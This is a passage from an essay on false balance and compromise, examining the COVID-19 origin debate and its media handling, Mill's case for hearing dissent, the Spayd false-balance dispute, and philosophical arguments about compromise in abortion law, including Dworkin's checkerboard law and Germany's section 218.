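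Doctors found the first known cases of COVID-19 in Wuhan in December 2019. The city had the Huanan market, which sold live wild animals, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a leading centre for research on bat coronaviruses. On 18 February 2020, the *Lancet* published *Statement in support of the scientists, public health professionals, and medical professionals* (Calisher, Carroll and colleagues, 2020), a letter in which 27 public health scientists condemned "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". They wrote that scientists who had studied the virus's genome overwhelmingly concluded that it came from wildlife, and they declared no competing interests.

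The letter was mostly a gesture of support for Chinese colleagues working under great strain. But "natural origin" is ambiguous, and a reader could easily read the letter as a condemnation of anyone who suspected an accident.

The zoologist Peter Daszak, who organised the letter, led EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that had funded and worked with the Wuhan institute for years. In an email published by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know (2021), he told potential signatories that the rumours were targeting scientists "with whom we've collaborated for many years". The *Lancet*'s readers didn't learn this from the letter. One of the letter's references was an early draft of the most influential paper on the virus's origin, so the same group's *EcoHealth Alliance orchestrated key scientists' statement on "natural origin" of SARS-CoV-2* isn't quite right to say that the letter cited nothing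 to refute a laboratory origin.

The final version of that paper, *The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2* (Andersen, Rambaut and colleagues, 2020), came out in March and compared the virus's genome with those of its relatives. The virus binds well to human cells, but in a way that earlier computer models had not predicted, so an engineer would have been unlikely to design it. It also wasn't built on any of the viruses that laboratories were known to use as a starting point. Some coronaviruses in pangolins had nearly the same binding region, which showed that one could evolve naturally.

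These are good arguments against engineering, but the paper's case against an accident was weaker. Andersen and colleagues acknowledged that laboratories had been growing related viruses for years and that the first SARS virus had escaped from laboratories before. They answered that a laboratory would have needed a very close relative of the new virus to start from, and nobody had described one. But laboratories don't publish every virus they hold. They ended by writing that it was "currently impossible to prove or disprove" the remaining theories, then that no laboratory scenario was plausible, and then that more data could change the balance.

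The publicity was more definite. In Medical Xpress's *The COVID-19 coronavirus epidemic has a natural origin, scientists say* (2020), Kristian Andersen says "we can firmly determine" that the virus arose through natural processes.

Almost a year later, on 8 February 2021, Facebook updated Rosen (2020), *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*, to add the claim that COVID-19 is "man-made or manufactured" to the list of claims it would remove. The list also included the claim that vaccines cause autism, which researchers had tested by comparing large numbers of vaccinated and unvaccinated children. Nobody had done anything comparable for the origin of the virus. A team convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) was still in Wuhan investigating the virus's origin on the day of the announcement.

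Read literally, Facebook's rule didn't cover a natural virus that had escaped by accident, but many people understood it more broadly. Times Higher Education's *Elite journals under scrutiny over role in Wuhan lab leak debate* (2021) describes the accidental leak as an idea that Facebook had banned and much of the press had derided as a fringe conspiracy theory.

### How it opened again

In March 2021, the team in Wuhan reported that a spillover through an intermediate animal was "likely to very likely" and a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely". In May, Bloom, Chan and 16 other scientists (2021) objected in *Science*. In *Investigate the origins of COVID-19*, they wrote that the report contained no findings that clearly supported either theory, and that only 4 of its 313 pages dealt with a laboratory accident. They wanted investigators to take both possibilities seriously until there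 was enough data.

Page counts are a poor measure of fairness, since a report on the shape of the Earth could reasonably give four pages, or none, to the view that it is flat. But the team had called an accident extremely unlikely when it had had little chance to look for one. Its Chinese members had collected and summarised the data, and the international members had worked from that. Even WHO's director-general thought the team had not examined the possibility enough.

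Zimmer and Gorman (2021) reported in the *New York Times* that many of the letter's signatories had not spoken out before. So the agreement of 2020 may have looked wider than it was, because people with doubts had kept quiet.

On 26 May, less than two weeks after the letter appeared, Facebook lifted its ban. In June, the *Lancet* added a long statement about Daszak's interests, although the statement didn't explicitly mention his work with the Wuhan institute (Times Higher Education, *Under fire Lancet admits conflict interest lab leak letter*). In July, 24 of the original signatories published a second letter, *Science, not speculation, is essential to determine how SARS-CoV-2 reached humans* (Calisher, Carroll and colleagues, 2021), with much fuller disclosures. One signatory declared continuing collaborations with the institute, and another had once sat on an advisory committee for one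 of its centres.

Readers needed to know about these ties to judge how strong the letter was as evidence. The ties don't show that the signatories were wrong about the virus, since experts on Chinese bat coronaviruses are likely to have worked with the Chinese scientists who study them.

It is hard to say how much harm closing the question early did. The Chinese government controlled most of the missing records and might have withheld them whatever Western journals and Facebook did. Some of the best evidence was lost before the argument began, when the authorities shut and disinfected the market on 1 January 2020. The loss of trust is easier to see. If Facebook removed someone's post about the virus's origin in March but would have allowed it in June, that person had some reason to doubt the rest of Facebook's list of false claims, including the entries on vaccines.

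### Where the question stands

The fullest recent review is WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), by its Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens. The group concluded that the weight of the available evidence suggests a spillover from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. It couldn't say where or when this happened.

Three findings point to the Huanan market. Many of the earliest known patients who had no reported connection with the market lived near it. Swabs from some stalls contained both the virus and genetic material from animals that can catch it, which the group considers the most compelling evidence of a possible spillover. The early genomes also fall into two lineages, which *The molecular epidemiology of multiple zoonotic origins of SARS-CoV-2* (Pekar, Magee and colleagues, 2022) attributes to separate jumps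 into people. Two jumps would be much more likely at a market full of infected animals than through two laboratory accidents with nearly the same virus.

Each finding leaves room for doubt. An infected shopper could have brought the virus to a crowded market, where it spread. A sick stallholder could have left virus beside traces of a healthy raccoon dog. No animal from the market tested positive, although investigators tested few of the susceptible species and many animals had probably gone by then. China also has more than 500 early genetic sequences that it hasn't shared, which might change how scientists understand the two lineages.

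The group found only speculation to support a laboratory accident. It couldn't rule one out, because China hasn't provided the health records of laboratory staff or information about safety at the Wuhan laboratories. This secrecy is only weak evidence of an accident, because China has also withheld information about the animals in the market and the farms that supplied them.

The group found no scientific evidence that favoured deliberate engineering over natural evolution. Its members were not unanimous, and four asked not to be listed as authors, one of whom also resigned. But 23 of the 27 original members later wrote in *COVID's origins*, published in *Nature*, that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin.

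American intelligence agencies have disagreed for years about the virus's origin. The table shows their positions in 2023, as WHO summarises them, and their stated confidence where the summary includes it.

| Agency | More likely origin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council and four agencies | Natural exposure to an animal | Low (stated in 2021) |
| Federal Bureau of Investigation | Laboratory incident | Moderate |
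| Department of Energy | Laboratory incident | Low |
| Central Intelligence Agency and one other | Undecided | None given |

In January 2025, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) shifted to favoring a laboratory origin, with low confidence. That March, German newspapers reported that Germany's foreign intelligence service had privately put the chance of a laboratory accident at 80% to 95% in 2020. WHO's group could not check the evidence behind any of these judgments, because the governments did not share it.

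The American agencies use "low confidence" to mean that their evidence is weak, so an agency can think a natural origin more likely than not and still have low confidence in that judgment. Such an agency might change its judgment after seeing one good document.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute surveyed 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other experts and published the results in 2024. On average, they gave a natural origin a 77% probability and a research accident 21%. The results suggest that informed people can take an accident seriously without thinking it likely, though the experts had mostly read the same papers, so their estimates aren't 168 separate pieces of evidence.

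The political debate has moved faster than the science. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) is subtitled "The True Origins of Covid-19". The release of Anthony Fauci's pandemic diaries in July 2026 revived the argument, according to Carlson's *Animal spillover?* (2026). The White House accused Fauci, who had led the US government's infectious disease institute, of pushing a "preferred narrative" of natural origin, according to Times of Oman's *White House reignites COVID lab-leak debate* (2026). The diaries are unlikely to show where the first patient caught the virus, though they may show what Fauci believed in 2020.

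### Open does not mean even

When WHO (2025) published the 2025 report, it quoted its director-general as saying that "all hypotheses must remain on the table", and said in the same announcement that the evidence favoured a spillover from animals. These statements are consistent, because a question can remain open even when one answer is more likely than the others. Someone who is 90% sure that the smell in their kitchen isn't gas should still call the gas company.

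How thoroughly to investigate a possibility depends on how likely it is, what is at stake, and how much an investigation could reveal. A one-in-five chance that a laboratory accident killed millions of people is a very good reason to ask for the laboratory's records, but it doesn't justify raising the estimate to one in two.

Splitting the difference over the answer makes even less sense here than it did with the number of gods, because nothing lies halfway between a spillover and a laboratory accident. The closest thing to a middle position is the "hybrid" that Democratic staff in the US House of Representatives called plausible in 2024. For example, a researcher might have caught the virus from a bat while collecting samples, which would be both a spillover and a research accident. But that is a third account of what happened, and giving something to both sides is no reason to believe it.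 It needs its own evidence, such as a record of the trip or of a researcher falling ill.

### Mill's case for hearing the other side

John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument against closing questions too early in *On Liberty* (1859). If a silenced opinion is true, people lose the chance to correct a mistake. If it is false, those who hold the true opinion forget the reasons for it, because nobody makes them defend it. Most often, Mill thought, the rival doctrines "share the truth between them", and people lose whatever part of it the unpopular one contained.

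In the last possibility, Mill is thinking of large doctrines made up of many claims, such as those of a party of order and a party of progress. One party may be right about the courts while the other is right about schools. This can sound like the argument to moderation, but the origin of COVID-19 is a single event, so Mill's remark gives no reason to expect the truth to lie between a market and a laboratory. His first possibility fits much better, since the silenced opinion might have been true.

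Mill agreed that we must act on our opinions, but he distinguished between presuming an opinion true because it has survived every attempt to refute it and assuming it true in order to prevent the attempt. Facebook could reply that it acted on its best judgment in February 2021 that the claim was false, but the natural origin of the virus had not yet survived much of an attempt to refute it.

A better defence of Facebook is that such posts could do harm. Mill allowed society to punish a speaker who tells an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house that corn dealers starve the poor, though he would have let a newspaper print the same opinion. The *Lancet* letter warned that conspiracy theories about the virus create prejudice, and the *Science* letter regretted the anti-Asian sentiment in some countries. The risk of harm is a reason to remove posts that incite people, but a much weaker reason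 to remove every post that makes the claim.

Mill opposed silencing people, but his argument does not oblige a broadcaster to invite them on air or a newspaper to give them half the page. He also expected the number of undisputed doctrines to grow as humanity improved. If the BBC declines to hold another debate on whether climate change is real, it silences no one, because deniers can still publish and speak elsewhere.

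### When the charge of false balance is itself partisan

People who complain about false balance can also be biased, as Liz Spayd, then the public editor of the *New York Times*, argued during the 2016 presidential election. According to Media Matters' *The New York Times Proves "False Balance" Is Ruining Good Campaign Coverage*, critics thought the paper's heavy coverage of Hillary Clinton's emails and her family's foundation made her look as flawed as Donald Trump.

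Spayd answered that these critics really wanted journalists to apply their own "moral and ideological judgments" to the candidates. She asked whether editors who decided that the emails mattered less than Trump's encouraging Russia to hack computers would next barely cover the emails at all. She wanted editors to judge each story on its merits. She also wondered about the critics' motives, since they mostly used the argument to support liberal causes.

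Pippenger, in *Confusion About False Balance at the Paper of Record*, replied that Spayd had conflated two complaints. One was that the coverage gave readers a false impression of how serious Clinton's conduct was, and the other was that the paper should hold back important stories because they might help Trump. Acting on the first would make the paper more accurate and acting on the second less so, and Spayd had mainly answered the second.

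Talking Points Memo's *The Crisis at The Times And That Public Editor Piece* concedes that some critics only mean that their side isn't as bad as the other. But it argues that editors judge every day how much a story matters, and that this judgment needn't be ideological. The blog post *No Mr Baquet that wasn't what happened* (2022) attacks Spayd's suspicion of motives. Spayd had called the journalist Jacob Weisberg's comment comparing Trump to rancid meat a partisan's explanation. Weisberg had no record of promoting Clinton, so the only sign of his partisanship was the comment itself.

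The replies have the stronger argument about 2016. Spayd's advice to judge stories on their merits is sound, but her better critics were asking for the same thing. A critic's motives don't change how lopsided the evidence is. They matter only when we have to take the critic's word for it, as readers had to with the 27 scientists in the *Lancet*.

Spayd's worry still applies to COVID-19. Critics who call coverage falsely balanced must already have a view about where the evidence points. Unless they show that evidence so others can check it, they are only asking an editor to drop a side.

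Whether the charge is fair can also change over time. In 2023, a group of North American scientists complained that the laboratory hypothesis was getting disproportionate emphasis. They had a much better case than anyone who said so in early 2020, because the main studies of the market had appeared by then. Michael Worobey, who worked on those studies, had earlier signed the *Science* letter calling for both hypotheses to be investigated, and his own research then supported a market origin.

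Supporters of the laboratory hypothesis can also close the question too early. The White House page opens with the "Proximal Origin" paper and how officials used it. If the officials overstated what the paper showed, that is a good reason to trust them less, but it is very little evidence of what happened in Wuhan.

### What a careful reader could have noticed in 2020

By 2020, climate scientists had decades of direct measurements of the atmosphere and oceans, but the evidence on the origin of COVID-19 was much less direct. Nobody had found an infected animal that could have started the outbreak, and the virus's closest known relative was only about 96% identical to it, too distant to be its immediate ancestor. Andersen and colleagues were using the genome to infer events that nobody had observed. Their paper made this clear by giving the 96% figure and listing the discoveries that would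 settle the matter, but people who read only the press coverage were unlikely to find out.

The experts were also less independent than they looked. Someone who read the *Lancet* letter in February and the "Proximal Origin" paper in March might have taken them as two independent confirmations, but the letter cited a draft of the paper. Several of the letter's other references analysed the same few genomes, and one came from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. A reporter could have learned this from the reference list. Daszak's connection with the institute was harder to find, though EcoHealth Alliance had named its Chinese partners in earlier publications. An ordinary reader who saw "no competing interests" had no reason to look for it, and nobody outside the group could have read the emails.

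Missing data was the hardest sign to interpret at first. In February 2020, most information about the virus was missing, as it would be a few weeks into any outbreak. The *Lancet* letter praised Chinese scientists for sharing their results openly, and they had in fact published the genome quickly. The gaps became more significant the longer they lasted. By February 2021, no one outside China had independently examined the laboratories' records, and WHO's team had not yet reported. Facebook could have waited for the team's report, which came out about seven weeks later.

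These signs need some care, because believers in almost any theory can point to missing records and experts with conflicts of interest, as people who thought 5G phone masts caused COVID-19 did. But radio waves can't create a virus, whereas laboratory accidents do happen. Andersen and colleagues pointed out, in the paper that dismissed a laboratory origin, that the first SARS virus had already escaped from laboratories.

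A careful reader in March 2020 could have concluded that the virus had probably come from animals, as earlier human coronaviruses had, that it was unlikely to be engineered, and that nobody had yet checked whether it had escaped from a laboratory. A newspaper could have reported all of this in one sentence, without giving the laboratory hypothesis equal space.

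## Abortion law: compromise as a way to act, not a way to find the truth

A legislature can't wait for people to agree about abortion the way someone unsure where COVID-19 came from can wait for better evidence. People who expect to disagree about abortion for the rest of their lives still need a law. If the legislature passes no new one, the old one stays in force, and women who are pregnant now have to live under it.

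Many opponents of abortion hold that a fetus is a living human being at an early stage of the same kind of life we are living. It develops gradually, and they argue that no point in its development is sharp enough to separate a being we may kill from one we may not. In 1989 the philosopher Don Marquis argued that killing an adult is wrong because it takes away everything the victim's future would have contained, and that a fetus has such a future too. His argument doesn't depend on religion or on calling the fetus a person.

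Many defenders of abortion rights reply that we can't wrong a being by killing it until it has some capacity for consciousness, which an early fetus lacks. Others, following Judith Jarvis Thomson, think abortion is often permissible even if the fetus has a full right to life. As *Rescuing Roe* (Simson and Simson, 2022) explains, Thomson held that this right doesn't include a right to whatever help one needs to stay alive. In her most famous example, you wake up connected to a violinist who will die unless he uses your kidneys for nine months. Opponents answer that parents owe their children more than they owe a stranger, and that an abortion usually kills the fetus instead of merely withdrawing help.

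Ann and Beth faced the question of whether people who disagree this much should treat each other as peers. They would also have to decide what law they could both live under if neither ever changed her mind.

### The checkerboard law

In *Law's Empire* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked why a divided country shouldn't pass what he called a checkerboard law, making abortion a crime for women born in even years and legal for women born in odd ones. Each side would get about half of what it wanted, but almost everybody rejects the idea at once. Dworkin thought most people would prefer either a general ban or a general right.

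It is surprisingly hard to say what is wrong with this compromise. Westmoreland (1991), in *Dworkin and Legal Pragmatism*, explains why Dworkin thought neither fairness nor justice rules it out. For Dworkin, fairness means giving people a roughly equal share of control over the laws, and a law that splits the cases evenly reflects an evenly split country very well.

As for justice, suppose 100,000 women a year want an abortion, half of them were born in even years, and everyone obeys the law. Someone who thinks every abortion is an injustice would count 100,000 injustices under a general right to abortion and 50,000 under the checkerboard law. Someone who thinks it unjust to refuse any of these women would count 100,000 under a general ban and 50,000 under the checkerboard law. Both should prefer the checkerboard law to losing outright, so even the use of birth years has a point.

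Dworkin concluded that we must care about something else, which he called integrity. A state has integrity if it acts on a coherent set of principles and applies them to everyone. A state that let a woman born in 1991 have an abortion but prosecuted her sister, born in 1992, for having one would lack integrity. To justify allowing the first abortion, it would have to say that the fetus has no right to life strong enough to override the woman's choice, and it would have to deny this to justify the prosecution.

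Westmoreland thinks justice alone can explain what is wrong with the checkerboard law. Dworkin's argument treats justice as minimising the total number of injustices. By that standard, a state should convict an innocent person whenever this would prevent more injustices than it caused. If justice instead requires the state to respect each person equally, the sister born in 1992 has a good complaint. Westmoreland adds that a state committed to minimising injustices could pass the checkerboard law without contradicting itself, because it would be applying a single principle. Integrity would then provide no objection to the law.

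In *Dworkin on the Value of Integrity*, Crowe agrees that integrity matters but denies that it is valuable in itself. He compares lawmakers to someone drafting a policy statement for a political party. The statement should be consistent with the party's platform because the drafter's job is to serve that platform. People likewise expect the law to serve certain basic values, even if they couldn't list them, and they object to a checkerboard law because it doesn't serve those values.

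Westmoreland explains the abortion case better. If the younger sister asks what about her or her pregnancy makes the difference, the state can tell her only that somebody had to lose. Integrity may explain more in another of Dworkin's examples, a law that forbids racial discrimination on buses but permits it in restaurants. Every Black resident would get the same mixture of protection and exposure, so none could complain of getting less than another, but the state would still be contradicting itself. Even here, most people would object mainly to the discrimination in restaurants, which is again an objection based on justice.

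### Limits by stage of pregnancy

Many countries allow abortion on request up to a certain week and restrict it after that. This gives something to each side, but the stage of a pregnancy, unlike, say, the year the woman was born, may bear on whether abortion is wrong. On a gradualist view, a fetus gains moral status as it develops. An embryo has little, a fetus that can feel pain has more, and a fetus about to be born has nearly as much as a baby. A gradualist would want early abortions to be easy to get and late ones to be rare even if everyone else in the country agreed with her. Her view lies between two others, but she doesn't hold it for that reason.

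A limit of this kind can also merely split the difference. Suppose one party wants a ban from conception, the other wants no limit before birth, and they settle on 19 weeks after conception because that is halfway. They can't say what changes at 19 weeks. The limit is also far from halfway when measured by the number of abortions. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, only about 1% of the abortions reported in 2021 took place that late, so the party that wants a ban would get one that covers half of pregnancy but very few abortions.

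In *Four Arguments Against Compromising Justice Internally*, Besson (2003) develops Dworkin's distinction between external and internal compromises. An external compromise limits one principle by another, independent principle, such as when an inheritance tax balances the freedom to leave property to one's children against equality. An internal compromise makes exceptions that no independent principle supports, such as allowing abortion only for women with blue eyes. Besson thinks internal compromises are at most a second-best choice. Some would be unworkable. For example, if a law declared a fetus half a person and gave it half the respect due to human life, no court could work out what that required. Others would be easy to apply, but both sides would think they were wrong.

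She also admits that laws limiting abortion by stage of pregnancy are hard to classify. Such a law might combine two separate principles, one about the fetus and one about the mother's dignity, or it might mix two conflicting ideas of what human life is.

One way to tell whether a limit merely splits the difference is to imagine that a party changes its demand. If the party that wanted no limit asked for 24 weeks instead, and the law then moved to 12, the law was a split. A limit based on when a fetus can feel pain should move only when somebody learns more about fetal pain. Exceptions can also help show whether a limit rests on a principle. Lawmakers who restrict abortion after 15 weeks because the fetus matters more by then can consistently make an exception for a woman whose life is in danger, because her life matters too. They would struggle to justify an exception for one province whose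 representatives held the deciding votes.

Neither check requires the lawmakers to defend the exact week. Development is gradual, so an argument will usually support a range of limits, just as good reasons for letting adults vote don't establish eighteen as the exact age. If the gradualist's argument supports any limit between 12 and 16 weeks, the legislators can bargain over the number without producing a checkerboard law. They can also vote for the same limit for different reasons. The gradualist may think it is right, while others think it is the best they could get.

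### Germany's law

In Germany, abortion is a crime under section 218 of the criminal code. But a woman and her doctor go unpunished if she requests the abortion, gets counselling at least three days beforehand, and has it within twelve weeks of conception. Such an abortion is still unlawful, and public health insurance usually won't pay for it. Abortion is lawful if the pregnancy seriously endangers the woman's life or health, or within twelve weeks of conception if the pregnancy results from rape.

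This arrangement grew out of reunification. East Germany had allowed abortion on request in the first twelve weeks of pregnancy since 1972, while West Germany required a reason such as a medical danger or serious hardship. In 1992, the reunited country's parliament passed a law that treated early abortions after counselling as lawful. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down that part in 1993. It held that the state has a duty to protect unborn life at every stage, even against the mother. But it allowed the state to rely on counselling instead of punishment early in pregnancy, because it reasoned that the state can protect the unborn only with the mother's help. Parliament passed the present rules in 1995.

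The result looks like a split: opponents of abortion get the official statement that it is wrong, and defenders get access to it. But the court defended it on practical grounds. Early in pregnancy, a woman may be the only person who knows she is pregnant, and threatening to prosecute her might only keep her away from anyone who could help her continue the pregnancy. This is different from the gradualist's argument, because the court denied that the right to life grows with development. The court's practical claim could turn out to be false if counselling made no difference to what women decide.

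The court's argument explains the counselling and the lack of punishment well, but not why the limit is twelve weeks instead of ten or fourteen. East Germans were used to twelve, which probably influenced the choice. So the law seems to be partly a reasoned position and partly a settlement.

The compromise hasn't ended the dispute. Some opponents of abortion say that a state can't be protecting the unborn if it issues the certificates women need to end their pregnancies. Some defenders say that the law stigmatises women and discourages doctors. In April 2024, a government-appointed expert commission recommended making early abortions lawful. Members of several parties introduced a bill that autumn, but parliament didn't vote on it before the election of February 2025. People were still arguing about the counselling system in the summer of 2026. *Antrag zur Schwangerschaftskonfliktberatung*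 (Hausding, 2026), a notice on the German parliament's website, lists for debate on 9 July a motion by the far-right party AfD to exclude the family-planning organisation pro familia from providing the counselling.

### Settling without resolving

Van Laar and Krabbe think that people who have argued seriously and got nowhere can reasonably settle their dispute by negotiating. In their example, the Dutch Labour and Liberal parties were forming a government in 2012. Labour wanted the country to get 18% of its energy from renewable sources by 2020, and the Liberals wanted 14%. If neither could persuade the other, they might agree on 16%.

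In such a deal, Labour can still believe that 18% would be best. It only has to accept that the Liberals won't be persuaded and that 16% is better than no policy. The two parties agree on what to do given their continuing disagreement about the best target. If both had come to think that 16% was the best target on its merits, they would have reached a resolution rather than a compromise, even though the number would be the same.

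Negotiation makes the most sense when both sides still hold their original views. If both have lost faith in their own proposals, they would do better to look for a new one together than to bargain over the old ones.

Van Laar and Krabbe warn against mistaking a settlement for a resolution. If a prosecutor asks for a year in prison and the accused claims to be innocent, they might agree on six months, but that wouldn't show that the accused deserved six months. People can also make the opposite mistake and refuse every compromise because they think accepting one means endorsing it. A legislator who opposes all abortion and votes to lower a limit from 24 weeks to 12 hasn't conceded that abortion at ten weeks is acceptable.

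Godden and Casey think the reasons for switching to negotiation usually fail. Besides their worry about overcharge, they argue that reasons aren't the sort of thing people can trade. Suppose a customer tells a car dealer that she won't buy a car because it may not have anti-lock brakes, and the dealer offers her $1,000 off. The discount doesn't address her objection, which the dealer could have answered by showing her that the car has the brakes or by offering to install them.

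Godden had earlier given the example of a divorcing couple who each call the other an unfit parent. A mediator might get them to share custody, but no rational judge should accept this without finding out whether both parents are fit. Van Laar and Krabbe replied in *Reply to David Godden’s Commentary on “Splitting a Difference of Opinion”* (2016) and returned to the subject later. They say they defend compromise only when people have a practical decision to make, and that the disputants in most controversies can't agree on a neutral judge.

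The objection about the car is right about beliefs, since taking $1,000 off the price doesn't show that the car is safe. But the discount could still be a good reason to buy the car if the customer decides she can manage without the brakes and wants the money. So the objection doesn't rule out bargaining over what to do.

The custody example is more serious because it counts against acting on the compromise as well as believing it. The child would have to live with an unfit parent and had no say in the deal. A court could also investigate the parents, so they can't claim that nobody can find out the truth. Neither point applies strongly to the Dutch energy target, where reasonable people could weigh cost against pollution differently even if they agreed on all the facts.

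A middle policy can also fail for practical reasons that its supporters would have noticed if they had kept arguing. If one engineer thinks a town needs a flood wall two metres high and another thinks it needs four, they might settle on three. That wall would be a metre higher than necessary if the first engineer is right, but too low to protect the town if the second is. Godden and Casey are therefore right to worry that people who expect to negotiate will stop discussing the question too soon. But people can keep debating an issue after they reach a settlement, as Germans have done with abortion for thirty years.

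Abortion resembles the custody case more than the energy target. Opponents of abortion think any compromise will harm the fetus, and defenders think legislators are bargaining over the bodies of women who have no part in the negotiations. *Compromise in Political Theory* (Spang, 2023) describes a similar objection by Ford, who says it would be absurd for the victims of an injustice to choose a representative who makes unnecessary concessions. This is a good reason to concede no more than necessary, but not to refuse every deal, since the victims may be worse off without one.

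### The miners

A middle course of action can be right even when no middle belief is true. Donald Regan devised a puzzle that shows this, and the philosopher Derek Parfit made it well known. Ten miners are trapped together in either shaft A or shaft B, the rescuers don't know which, and floodwater is coming. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the right one saves all ten miners, and blocking the wrong one drowns them all. If the rescuers block neither, the water divides between the shafts and kills only one miner.

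Suppose the rescuers think the miners are equally likely to be in each shaft. The table shows how many miners each choice would save, with the average in the last column.

| Choice | If the miners are in A | If the miners are in B | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The rescuers should block neither shaft. They would be wrong to believe there are five miners in each, since they know all ten are together. They also know that blocking neither isn't the best choice, because blocking the right shaft would save everybody, but they don't know which shaft that is.

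The answer changes if they become confident enough. If their credence that the miners are in A is *p*, blocking A saves 10*p* miners on average, which is more than the nine saved by blocking neither only if *p* is above 0.9. Blocking B is best if *p* is below 0.1, and blocking neither is best in between. At exactly 0.9 or 0.1, two choices are equally good.

Blocking neither shaft is right because it saves nine miners, not because it lies between the other two options. If it saved only four, the rescuers should pick a shaft to block, even with only a 50% chance of choosing correctly. Similarly, the party guest was better off reaching the station by ten than compromising on half past ten.

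The puzzle can also show why people who disagree might settle. Suppose one rescuer is 95% sure that the miners are in A, another is 95% sure that they are in B, and neither can persuade the other. Each expects to save 9.5 miners by following her own plan, 0.5 by following the other's, and nine by blocking neither shaft. If they have to agree before they can move the sandbags, they should leave both shafts open. Each then expects to save half a miner fewer than under her own plan, but she avoids a plan that she thinks would be a disaster, and neither has to change her mind about where the miners are.

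Legislators are unlikely to find an abortion law like that. Free contraception and more money for parents might come close, since they could reduce the number of abortions without forcing anybody to continue a pregnancy. But some opponents of abortion object to contraception too. The larger difficulty is that the rescuers both want to save as many miners as possible, while the two sides on abortion disagree about what counts as a loss, so they can't draw up a table of expected results that both would accept.

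### Peace, respect and shared rule

People who can't agree on such a table may still have good reasons to compromise. The simplest is to keep the peace, since a settlement that satisfies nobody can stop a dispute from turning violent or paralysing a government. Disputes over abortion seldom threaten civil war, but a law that both sides can tolerate may last, and women and doctors can plan around it more easily than around one that changes after every election.

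Another reason to compromise is respect. The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson argue that citizens should accommodate their opponents' moral convictions as far as they can without giving up their own. For example, a majority that legalises abortion could let doctors who object refuse to perform it, provided that patients can find another doctor.

Besson points out that respect can also count against compromise. If half the country believes in a ban and half in a right to abortion, a law halfway between them may express a view that nobody holds. Passing it isn't obviously more respectful to the losing side than holding a fair vote. This objection is strong against the checkerboard law but weaker against leaving doctors free to refuse, because that concession responds to a reason the other side gives.

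Daniel Weinstock, another political philosopher, adds reasons for compromise based on sharing power. No democracy gives all its citizens equal influence, and a group that loses every vote lives under laws it had no part in shaping. A concession from the winners can partly make up for this. We might also prefer to live in a society where the winners don't take everything. One of Weinstock's arguments does bear on the truth: both sides have limited knowledge and may have missed something. But investigating the question together would address that concern better than bargaining, which could just as easily leave out the better side's best point.

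Simon Căbulea May rejects all such arguments and holds that the only good reasons for moral compromise in politics are pragmatic. In his view, a party should accept a worse law if it can't get a better one, or if holding out would sacrifice too much. May and Weinstock disagree most clearly about a party that has the votes to pass everything it wants. Weinstock thinks it may still have a reason to concede something, while May thinks it has one only if the concession will help it later.

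May seems right about the gravest questions. A legislator who is sure that abortion kills children could hardly allow thousands of deaths for the sake of sharing power, and one who is sure that a ban violates women's most basic rights could hardly trade those away either. Weinstock's reasons are more convincing when the stakes are lower, as with an energy target, or when the winners aren't so sure of themselves. (May's position also leaves room for many concessions, since a party with a majority today may need its opponents' goodwill after the next election.)

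### Rotten compromises

The philosopher Avishai Margalit thinks we should accept many bad compromises for the sake of peace, but never a "rotten" one. He defines a rotten compromise as an agreement to establish or maintain an inhuman regime, one that treats people with cruelty and humiliation. He thinks such regimes destroy the basis of morality, which is treating one another as fellow human beings.

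The three-fifths clause of the US Constitution fits his description. The delegates who drafted the Constitution in 1787 had to decide how to count each state's population when allotting seats in the House of Representatives. Those from the states most dependent on slavery wanted to count enslaved people in full, and many from other states wanted to leave them out. The delegates agreed to count three fifths of the enslaved population.

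In the debate over the three-fifths clause, the slaveholders' side wanted the higher number. Enslaved people couldn't vote, so counting them gave more power to the people who owned them. People often take the clause to mean that an enslaved person was three fifths of a human being, which gets the politics backwards. After the census of 1790, Virginia had 19 seats in the House. It would have had 13 if only its free population had counted, and 22 if everybody had.

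The fraction wasn't an estimate of anything either. It came from a 1783 tax proposal under which states would have paid according to their population, so the slave states wanted a low count of enslaved people and the other states wanted a high one. By 1787 the two sides had switched positions, though nobody had learned anything new about enslaved people in those four years.

Defenders of the clause can argue that the southern states would have refused to join the union without it, and that a separate southern country might have kept slavery longer. This is hard to assess, and Margalit's rule would forbid the deal even if it were true. It seems clear that a fairer fraction wouldn't have made the deal acceptable. Both sides had made concessions, and the result was reasonably even between them. But they were dividing power over people who had no part in the agreement, and the clause strengthened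 a regime that bought and sold those people.

Some people on each side of the abortion dispute would call the other side's law rotten too, because they believe it allows the killing of the unborn or forces women to give birth. Gutmann and Thompson doubt that any general principle can separate acceptable compromises from unacceptable ones, and think we have to look at each case. Margalit's rule is narrower than a general principle and probably sound, but it can't settle whether to compromise on abortion. Applying it would first require showing that the other side's law is cruel, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.
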